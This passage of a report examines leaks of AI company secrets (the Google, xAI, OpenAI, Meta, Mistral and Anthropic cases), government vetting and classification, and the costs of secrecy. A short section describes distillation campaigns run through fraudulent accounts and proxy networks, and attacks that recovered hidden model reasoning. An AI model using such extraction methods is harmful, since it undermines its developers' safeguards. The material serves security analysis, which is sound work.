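- **8 December:** He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work and has no plans to leave. He signs a statement that he has deleted all copies of company information, and doesn't mention the earlier files.
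- **14 December:** He books a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.
- **26 December:** He resigns.
- **29 December:** Google learns that he presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing in November as the chief executive of his own company, Zhisuan. It cuts off his access, locks his laptop, searches his network history and finds the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

By then, the oldest uploads had been in Google's logs for 19 months. The company had a good reason to search the logs on 8 December, but it apparently relied on Ding's word and waited another three weeks. Evidence at the trial showed that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He must therefore have done it during the delay, after signing the statement.

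Ding also had a colleague scan his badge at the office on three days in December while Ding was in China. Google's location alert was meant to catch mismatches between badges and logins, but the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) doesn't mention it catching one. Google discovered this by watching footage from the building's entrance.

### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The trial concerned 105 documents rather than the 1,000 files in the indictment because prosecutors had to prove that each document contained a trade secret.

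In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned those seven convictions because the evidence was too weak that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, as economic espionage requires. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government. The theft convictions stand. In June, the judge had called the evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan "overwhelming", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

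Atkins (2026) reports in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* that prosecutors wanted a sentence of nearly six years, while Ding asked for home confinement. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. The judge also ordered two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for such a systematic theft.

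In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was appealing at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The convictions establish that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that anyone else used them. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors argued that the documents would have let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer.

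### xAI and the engineer who left for OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has not proved its allegations against a former engineer in court. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, the company accused Xuechen Li of stealing trade secrets, breaking his confidentiality agreement, committing fraud and violating a state law on computer access. Li was one of its first engineers. xAI said he sold about $7 million of its shares, resigned three days later and planned to join OpenAI.

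NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* (2025) reports xAI's allegation that Li renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide what he had copied. He signed an exit certificate on 28 July. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reports that a routine security review revealed irregularities after he had left. xAI sued a month after he signed the certificate, so it discovered the alleged theft much faster than Google discovered Ding's, but still too late to stop the files from leaving. xAI's other listed precautions included background checks and encrypted laptops, but encryption only protects data if a laptop is lost and can't stop an authorised user from copying it.

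xAI also claimed that Li had confessed. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company said he admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present. This is xAI's account of an admission, not an admission in court. Li's lawyer accepted at a hearing in September 2025 that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. But he worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, because there was also a criminal investigation, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports. A temporary order limits what a defendant may do while a case continues, and doesn't decide whether he stole anything.

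xAI sued OpenAI as well, in September 2025, over eight employees who had moved there at around the same time. It alleged that two of them stole source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter. But xAI didn't claim that the recruiter had told them to do it, as Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* points out.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). xAI filed a new version in March with more detail about how OpenAI had recruited Li, and she dismissed that in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that she considered asking a candidate about past projects and working out where he would fit best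 to be routine parts of hiring. If such questions were enough, any employer who asked about someone's previous job could face a lawsuit.

xAI's logs could at best show that its own employees had copied files. To win against OpenAI, it also needed facts about what OpenAI did, and its internal controls don't record what happens at another company.

### The hacked staff forum at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing unnamed people. According to the newspaper, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government,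 and no customer information had leaked.

The OpenAI forum breach is the only one of the six cases in which the stolen material was mainly conversation. Keeping the forum separate from the research computers apparently protected the weights and the code, but not the ideas discussed on the forum. Smaller discussion groups and a rule for deleting old messages would have left less to steal. The public evidence doesn't show how long the hacker had access or how OpenAI found out.

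### Weights that outsiders published

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, a link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Every approved researcher had a complete copy on a computer that Meta didn't control, so Meta could only rely on the researchers to keep to the licence. Meta tried to have copies removed, but they had already spread. The lasting damage from the leak is hard to judge because in July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

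Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous account put an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. He described the copy as quantised and watermarked. Watermarks in weights can survive quantisation, so the watermark may have identified the customer. Mensch's statement doesn't establish this, because a company with few early customers might also have found the source by asking them.

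### Source code in a public package

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. An update included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the program's original code. An outside researcher announced the leak online, and other people quickly copied the code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data had leaked.

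The code ran on users' computers and didn't include the model's weights, but it revealed how Anthropic had built the product around the model. DLP software that checks for suspicious uploads might well let an official release through, because the release system is supposed to publish files. An automatic check of the package for unexpected file types would have taken little effort and probably would have caught the mistake.

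### What the six cases have in common

| Case | What left, and how | How it came to light | Controls that helped | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Chip and data-centre designs, as PDFs uploaded to a personal account | After 19 months, through a later upload and a public pitch | Monitoring of the later upload; logs, once Google searched them | Theft convictions, under appeal |
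| xAI, 2025 | Allegedly the whole codebase, in renamed and compressed files | About a month or less after he left, through a routine review | The security review | Allegations, a reported admission and a temporary order |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of designs, through a hacked forum | Unknown; the public learned more than a year later | Separation of the forum from research systems | Press, citing unnamed people |
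| Meta, 2023 | Model weights, posted online | Publicly, about a week after the announcement | None known | The leak was public; the leaker is unknown |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an old model, through a customer's employee | Publicly, within days | Perhaps the watermark | Chief executive's statement |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Source code, in a software release | Publicly, through an outside researcher | None known | Company's admission |

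In five of the six cases, the material got out without a break-in, either through people who had permission to hold it or because the company sent it out itself. For LLaMA this is an inference, since a hacker could have taken a researcher's copy. Better passwords and software updates would have done little to prevent these leaks.

The companies quickly learned about public leaks but were slower to discover others. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic didn't need detection software because strangers were already downloading the files. Google investigated thoroughly only after a second upload and news of the investor conference. xAI was faster, perhaps because it reviewed the activity of someone who had just left.

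Logs were the most useful control in the Google case, but only after somebody had a reason to read them. This suggests a simple improvement. When a company catches an employee uploading files to a personal account, it should search that person's past uploads the same day and suspend their work account until the search is finished. Google could also have blocked uploads to personal accounts by default and made exceptions on request.

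Nothing public indicates that a classification label or a canary trap identified anyone in these six cases. Mistral's watermark comes closest. The lack of known successes is weak evidence against such methods, because few AI companies are known to use them and a company that caught someone this way might not disclose it.

### Controls as evidence in court

Labels, access lists and logs also help companies win lawsuits. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* traces this test to section 1839(3) of Title 18 of the US Code. An indictment of one engineer contains several paragraphs on Google's security guards, badge readers and training courses because prosecutors had to prove that Google had tried to protect the files.

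Each control supports a different part of such a case:

- A label shows that the employee had reason to know the file was secret.
- An access list shows that the owner restricted who could read it.
- A log shows who copied it, and when.
- A signed agreement or exit certificate shows what the employee promised.

Ding's lawyers attacked the first two, arguing that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some documents had no confidentiality notice, and that patents had already made part of the information public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). "No one seemed to know what the system was," his lawyer Grant Fondo said of the labels. The jury convicted Ding on every count after three hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

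Ding could have been convicted even if Google protected some of the files very weakly. The jury must have considered Google's measures reasonable, but that is a much lower standard than effective. If 160,000 people really could open a document, and each independently had a 1-in-100,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 80%.

In an earlier case, defendants who had taken the chemical company DuPont's method for making a white pigment argued that the government should have to prove the technology had never been disclosed. A federal appeals court disagreed and said the government had to prove only that reasonable measures were taken to keep it secret. The court also held that the fine details could remain secret even if some of the technology was public, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction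 for Economic Espionage*. That reasoning weakens the argument from Google's patents, since a patent can describe a chip in general terms without giving its full specifications.

Companies plan to use their information controls as evidence in court. In its suit against OpenAI, xAI attached employment agreements and the restraining order against Li. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* describes them as support for the claim that xAI had adequately protected its secrets. The law firm considered the order particularly important because the judge who issued it had found that xAI was likely to succeed against Li. The suit against OpenAI still failed because it lacked facts about OpenAI's own conduct.

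If the suit had gone further, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the stolen information. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be among the hardest questions in such cases. A finished model doesn't reveal which training methods its developers used. Individual marks could help here where logs can't. If a rival's codebase contained one employee's marked version of a file, that would be strong evidence that the rival had received the file. This wouldn't work if someone had rewritten the code first.

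A company that cares only about meeting the legal test could use only confidentiality agreements, labels and logs. Those would help it sue someone like Ding but wouldn't have stopped him. They also do little against a thief abroad whom American courts can't reach.

### The leaks that leave no file

Six cases are too few for statistics, and they aren't a fair sample, because a leak becomes known only if someone discovers it and publishes it, sues or talks to a reporter. OpenAI didn't announce the theft from its forum, and the public learned of it only because people spoke to the New York Times. Ding's earlier uploads might have stayed hidden if he had not uploaded more files in December 2023 and pitched his company at a conference.

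Companies are more likely to discover leaks that involve files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 employees leak by copying files and 60 leak by talking. If companies discover half of the copying and one in 30 of the conversations, they will know of 20 leaks by copying and two by talking. Files will then account for about 91% of known leaks, even though most leaks happened through conversation. The Ding and Li cases are consistent with this, since the evidence in both came largely from computer records.

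The known cases also omit attempted leaks that a control stopped. If DLP software blocks an upload and the employee gives up, there is no court case and usually no news report. The six cases therefore can't show how often controls succeed.

The time to discovery is also biased downward, because the leaks that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing from the known cases. If an engineer started copying files in 2024 and her employer takes five years to notice, the theft will not appear in any list of cases until 2029.

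## What government clearances and classification have and have not prevented

Governments have vetted staff and labelled documents for far longer than AI companies, and the United States has published a good deal about how its system fails. The public record includes studies of more than 200 Americans involved in espionage and detailed accounts of individual leaks.

### How a person gets a clearance

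Nobody can apply for an American clearance on their own initiative. RAND divides the process into up to six steps, and DCAA, a Pentagon audit agency, describes what the investigators do:

1. An employer with classified work makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the applicant.
2. She fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and may have to give fingerprints.
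3. Officials make a first check and may grant an interim clearance so that she can start work.
4. Investigators search police, credit and other records, and may interview her and her co-workers.
5. Adjudicators weigh the results and decide whether she is eligible.
6. The government enrols her in continuous vetting, which means that it keeps checking records for changes such as an arrest.

A clearance covers information up to Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. Need-to-know is a separate decision, which falls to whoever controls the document.

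About four million people were eligible for access to classified information in the late 2010s, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out 95% of federal background investigations, according to its *Personnel Vetting*, and its *Personnel Security* puts the total at over two million a year.

Vetting is slow. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the fastest 90% of cases for contractors' staff took 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. ClearanceJobs later reported 243 and 197 days. The backlog of investigations had fallen by 56% in a year, to about 117,000 cases, according to the government's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), but adjudication now takes more than half the total time. GAO, which audits the government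 for Congress, found that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every stage. These figures may be wrong, since *What DCSA Actually Does*, a job-board blog post, relays a GAO finding that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate.

An eight-month wait for a Top Secret clearance is long in AI research. If rivals will discover a training method within six months, it will no longer be secret by the time a new employee is cleared to work on it, unless she starts on an interim clearance.

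### Staff who are not citizens

Only American citizens can hold an ordinary US security clearance. A foreign national with rare skills may get a "limited access authorisation", which covers only specified information, up to the Secret level. An AI company that adopted the same rule would have to exclude its foreign researchers from its most sensitive projects.

Export law can restrict foreign staff even when nothing is classified, because sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national counts as an export. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) describes John Reece Roth, a professor in Tennessee who let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on drone technology for the US Air Force despite warnings that this was illegal. A court sentenced him to four years in prison.

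Some evidence links foreign ties to spying. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* examined 148 Americans caught spying up to 1998 and found that at least 39% had foreign relatives, a much higher share than among all cleared staff. But in most of these cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives were in or from friendly countries. The study covers only American citizens, so it can't show whether foreign employees are more likely to spy.

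### How documents become secret

Under a 2009 executive order, an official classifies information according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security. The threshold is "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must also set a date or event for declassification. Only about two thousand officials can make these decisions, but anyone who reuses classified material must carry over its marking. If an analyst quotes one Secret paragraph in an otherwise unclassified report, the whole report becomes Secret.

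Officials have admitted for decades that the government classifies too much. In 2004, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that perhaps half of all classification was unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read shouldn't have been secret. Both figures are impressions, but in 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, audited 1,353 records that agencies had withdrawn from public shelves at the National Archives. It judged that 24% clearly didn't qualify for withdrawal and another 12% were doubtful. Most of these were old papers that researchers had already been able to read, so the error rate for new documents could be quite different.

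Officials have more reason to classify than to release, because they will rarely suffer for labelling a harmless memo Secret but may lose their jobs for releasing a real secret. Managers at an AI company face the same choice. If they mark every design note "Highly restricted", the company must either give hundreds of people access to that level or stop them from working, and staff will learn to ignore the label. Justice Potter Stewart warned of this last effect in 1971, when the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

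### What is known about American spies

Herbig's study, written for the US Defense Department, covers 209 Americans involved in espionage or related crimes between 1947 and 2015. About two-thirds of them (138) had passed government vetting and held a clearance when they began, including 95 at Top Secret or above.

That doesn't prove vetting is useless, because people with clearances have the most secrets to sell. A fair test would compare them with similar people who had the same access without vetting, but no such group exists. Only about two cleared offenders a year are known, among millions of clearance holders. At the invented rate used earlier for AI staff, a 0.1% chance of leaking each year, four million holders would include 4,000 leakers a year. The true number lies somewhere between the two, because such studies include only the spies who came to light, as *Americans Who Spied Against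 Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) acknowledges. They also leave out most careless talk.

| Share of offenders, by when they began | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Were 40 or older | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Failed to pass on any information | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

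Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers heartening. Some of the decline may be an illusion, because the data leave out anyone still spying undetected. Marta Velazquez, who worked for several American agencies, had been a Cuban agent for 30 years before the public learned of her in 2013.

Most offenders volunteered, and foreign intelligence services recruited little more than a quarter of them. A company that looked only for people whom a foreign service had planted or approached would miss most of them. Money was the main motive in 55.4% of the cases in *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 2010), but Herbig found it in only 28% of cases that began after 1990. Divided loyalties came next, at 22%.

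Many spies began spying during a personal crisis, sometimes long after their first background check. *Psychology of Espionage*, a CIA article, treats an acute crisis as one of the essential conditions for spying and draws on a project that interviewed more than 40 imprisoned spies. In Herbig's data, a third of offenders had trouble with debt and about a tenth had marital problems in the months before they started spying. This is the argument for continuous vetting, but personal troubles are much less useful for identifying a spy, because a great many loyal employees also have debts or get divorced.

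Sixty-two of the 209 had no clearance when they began. Twenty-two of those worked with an accomplice who had or once had access, and ten relied on their memory of secrets from earlier jobs. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, wrote down what he still remembered about tracking submarines after his clearance was revoked and left it on thumb drives in a hollow tree. His supposed Russian contacts were undercover FBI agents, and he was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

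*How Spies Are Caught* lists four main ways that investigators find spies: American sources inside foreign intelligence services, routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from friends or spouses, and the spies' own mistakes. Sources inside foreign services exposed about half of the offenders who held clearances. Repeat vetting has had some successes. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did badly on a routine lie-detector test in October 1995, which led to an investigation and his arrest 13 months later. But Cuba gave Velazquez and her recruit Ana Montes, a senior analyst, practice in taking such tests, and Montes spied for about 17 years.

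### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in his memoir that each person should know everything they needed to do their job and nothing else. Tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium without knowing what it was for.

Groves's rule was looser at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists discuss one another's problems at a regular colloquium, because he thought they would solve them too slowly otherwise.

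At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who described the design of the plutonium bomb in detail in 1945. Groves had relied on British vetting, and the British had accepted Fuchs despite reports that he was a communist. Fuchs would have had access to most of what he betrayed even under a strict need-to-know rule, because he worked on implosion, which set off the bomb by crushing its plutonium core with explosives.

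David Greenglass, an Army machinist, had narrower access than Fuchs and could supply only crude sketches of parts, which suggests that compartments limited what a low-level spy could give away. But the Soviet Union also had Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist who volunteered his own account of implosion, which Soviet scientists could check against Fuchs's. George Koval, a Soviet agent at Oak Ridge, got around the compartments because his job monitoring radiation took him to many parts of the site.

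None of the Manhattan Project's own controls exposed Fuchs. American codebreakers identified him in 1949 from Soviet telegrams sent during the war, and he confessed in January 1950. By then, the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved it a year or two. At an AI company, the closest equivalents to Fuchs are the senior researchers who put a training method together, and the closest to Koval are the engineers who keep every team's computers running.

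### Reality Winner and the print log

Reality Winner, a 25-year-old contractor in Georgia with a Top Secret clearance, printed an intelligence report about Russian hacking around 9 May 2017 and sent it to The Intercept, a news site. According to Good Morning America (2017), The Intercept asked the government for comment on 30 May, the FBI learned of the leak on 1 June, and Winner confessed on 3 June.

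The agency that owned the report examined The Intercept's copy and noticed creases, which suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out of a secure building. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), an audit showed that six people had printed the report. Only Winner, of the six, had exchanged emails with The Intercept, as Good Morning America also reported.

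This search avoided the base-rate problem that causes so many false alarms in behaviour analytics, because the agency already knew which document had leaked. One of six people was very probably responsible, and the agency then used a second log to identify Winner. Outside researchers later noticed that the published scan also contained faint yellow dots, which many colour printers add to record their serial number and the time of printing. The dots marked that printed copy individually, but the affidavit relied on the log.

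Tracing the leak through the print log took a good deal of luck. If Winner had photographed her screen, the log would have been useless, and the suspects would have included everyone who had opened the report. The Intercept could also have described the report without showing the agency a copy. The controls did not stop the leak. Winner admitted that she had no need to know the report's contents, but she could still find and print it, and three weeks passed before anyone noticed. In 2018, a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

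### Jack Teixeira and the unreported warnings

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with people he knew from the chat service Discord for more than a year before his arrest in April 2023. The documents included intelligence on the war in Ukraine. His job maintaining computer networks at an intelligence unit on Cape Cod gave him access to far more than he needed to read.

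His Top Secret clearance raises doubts about the original vetting. Prosecutors later said that, before he received it, his high school had suspended him over remarks about weapons and the police had refused him a firearms permit because of the incident.

Teixeira's colleagues knew he was looking for intelligence unrelated to his work, and superiors had told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that three people who understood their duty to report this to security officials "intentionally failed to do so" (quoted in Task & Purpose). If any of them had reported it, the leaks could have ended several months earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing secrets to outsiders (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The Air Force disciplined 15 people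 and removed the wing's commander. Teixeira pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

People are often reluctant to report colleagues. Herbig cites a 1994 survey in which the public was evenly divided on whether to immediately report someone who broke security rules or first advise the person to stop. Later research for the Defense Department found that cleared staff rarely reported one another, but people in focus groups said they would if the behaviour was serious and clearly related to security. The Teixeira case casts doubt on this, because three people in his unit kept quiet about behaviour that was plainly related to security.

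### What a private company can copy

Clearance rules require a person to be vetted and to need the information for their work, and an AI company can easily adopt the same two requirements. The Winner and Teixeira cases show that software has to enforce the second one, because both people had passed vetting and could still open documents unrelated to their jobs. A company can also keep print logs like the one that narrowed the search for Winner.

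An AI company can tell staff exactly what to report, such as a colleague who keeps secret files at home or repeatedly asks about other teams' projects. Reports should go to someone outside the team, since Teixeira's unit handled its concerns about him internally. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post, suggests that most such reports should lead to help for the employee. That may make colleagues more willing to speak up about someone in debt or distress, although the post does not test the idea.

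Much of the rest depends on state powers. A company can check an applicant's references and, with her permission, her credit and criminal records, but it can't compel other people to answer questions about her or recruit informants inside a foreign intelligence service. It can't tap a suspect's phone or watch an embassy for visitors. American law bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors. It also generally forbids them to reject permanent residents and refugees in favour of citizens, unless a law or government contract requires it.

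Penalties for taking government and company secrets also differ. Teixeira was sentenced to 15 years in prison for leaking government secrets, while Linwei Ding was sentenced to less than a year for stealing Google's secrets. A company can fire and sue a leaker, but only prosecutors can seek a prison sentence.

The government grants clearances for access to its own classified information, so a company can't simply buy them for its staff. A training method that a company developed with its own money doesn't normally count as such information. The cleared staff that RAND recommends at its top security level would usually have to get their clearances through government work, and those clearances would not by themselves make the company's own methods classified.

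## The costs of secrecy, and the leaks controls cannot stop

An AI company couldn't keep a method secret forever, even with a government's powers. Rivals can hire its researchers, read its papers, make the same discovery themselves, or train their models on its model's answers. Labels, clearances and monitoring do little to prevent this, and they slow research down. Secrecy also hides the company's methods from outsiders who might find flaws in them.

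### How long a secret can last

Suppose rivals would get a method lawfully at a rate of u times a year, and people leak it illicitly at a rate of l times a year. If both rates are constant and independent, the secret lasts for an average of

T = 1/(u + l) years.

Even perfect controls, which would reduce l to zero, can't make the average longer than 1/u. With the annual risk of 0.1% per person used earlier, which is an invented figure, l is about 1 when 1,000 people know the secret and 0.05 when 50 do.

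| Average time before rivals get the method lawfully (invented) | Secret's average life if 1,000 people know it | If 50 people know it | If nobody leaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4 months | 5.9 months | 6 months |
| Two years | 8 months | 22 months | 2 years |
| Five years | 10 months | 4 years | 5 years |

Cutting the group that knows a secret from 1,000 people to 50 protects it for less than two extra months if rivals would make the same discovery in six months, but for more than three extra years if they would need five years. To know which case applies, a company would have to know how close its rivals are to the discovery, which they also keep secret.

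Rivals who repeat a secret experiment may get the wrong result. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives an example from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1940, Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. The German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement in early 1941, got too high a figure, and concluded that graphite wouldn't work in a reactor. With no published figure to check against, the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the project, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

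### Researchers who leave and papers that stay public

California law voids nearly all non-compete clauses, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco company and start at a competitor the next day. She may not take files or disclose trade secrets, but she may use her general skill and experience. She also knows which approaches failed, and that knowledge could save her new employer months of work. Compartments help a little by limiting what she learns before she leaves.

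California law also weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison with trading firms, which he admires for keeping secrets that someone could give away in an hour. Many of those firms pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, and much of what they know may be out of date by the time they return. AI companies in California generally can't enforce such a wait.

Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese company could offer a researcher $100 million to move. Friends told him that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper and offered them senior jobs. That account is hearsay, but DLP systems cannot stop a researcher from accepting such an offer. Chinese companies also have plenty of talent at home. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees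 in China, and more and more of them stay there to work.

Researchers have already published many of the most important ideas, including the transformer and mixture-of-experts models. Aschenbrenner gives this as one reason many companies could build good models in 2024.

Rivals also publish their methods, so an American company that guards a way to save computing power may find that a competitor has already described something similar. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports by DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power. They attribute this at least partly to DeepSeek's better methods, including distillation. However, the company's well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

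### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation (training one model on another's answers) gives a rival some of the benefit of a secret training method without revealing the method.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique that companies widely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

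The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another automatically.

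It is unclear how much the rivals gained. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. It is not illegal, according to the report. Chinese officials defended it to American counterparts as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

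Companies can make copying a model's answers less useful by hiding the steps the model works through before it answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that these steps are especially valuable for training another model because they may contain information missing from the final answer. In OpenAI's tests, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and updated ones. No outsider ran the tests, and a rival can still train on the visible answers.

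### What a four-month lag measures

The speed at which competitors catch up might give some measure of all this leakage. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took that day's best open model and found the last date on which it would have roughly matched the best closed model. The average lag was four months, compared with the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

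The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

The true lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Closed companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

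Estimates for hacking skills are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

None of these figures measures how many secrets leaked. A competitor can reach the same score with different methods, or with methods it read about, rediscovered or got from a new employee. It can also train on answers from the leader's model. A competitor that stole every secret might still be months behind because it lacked chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, and that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind. Secrets that pass between two closed companies would affect how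 far open models lag only if they changed how fast the leader improved.

### What secrecy cost American inventors in the Second World War

The best measurements of the costs of secrecy come from US patent policy in the 1940s. From 1940, the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, with no right of appeal. It also withheld the patent, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed the invention risked up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 applications, and cancelled nearly all those still in force at once in November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study the orders' effects.

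Gross first compared companies' patenting before and after the war. Companies were less likely to patent in a field after the war if a larger share of their wartime applications in that field had received secrecy orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war and for those without government research contracts. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a real change in research is more likely, since large companies would otherwise have reacted more strongly.

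Gross then asked whether secrecy had stopped others from building on the inventions. Officials had chosen the important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would mislead. He instead compared secret patents from early in the war, which stayed secret for years, with those from 1945, which stayed secret for months, measuring each group against ordinary patents of the same type and year. Among companies without government research contracts, the 1945 patents were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came mostly from citations by inventions filed three or four years later, and then faded. This suggests that secrecy delayed a generation of follow-on work but did not permanently prevent others from using the ideas.

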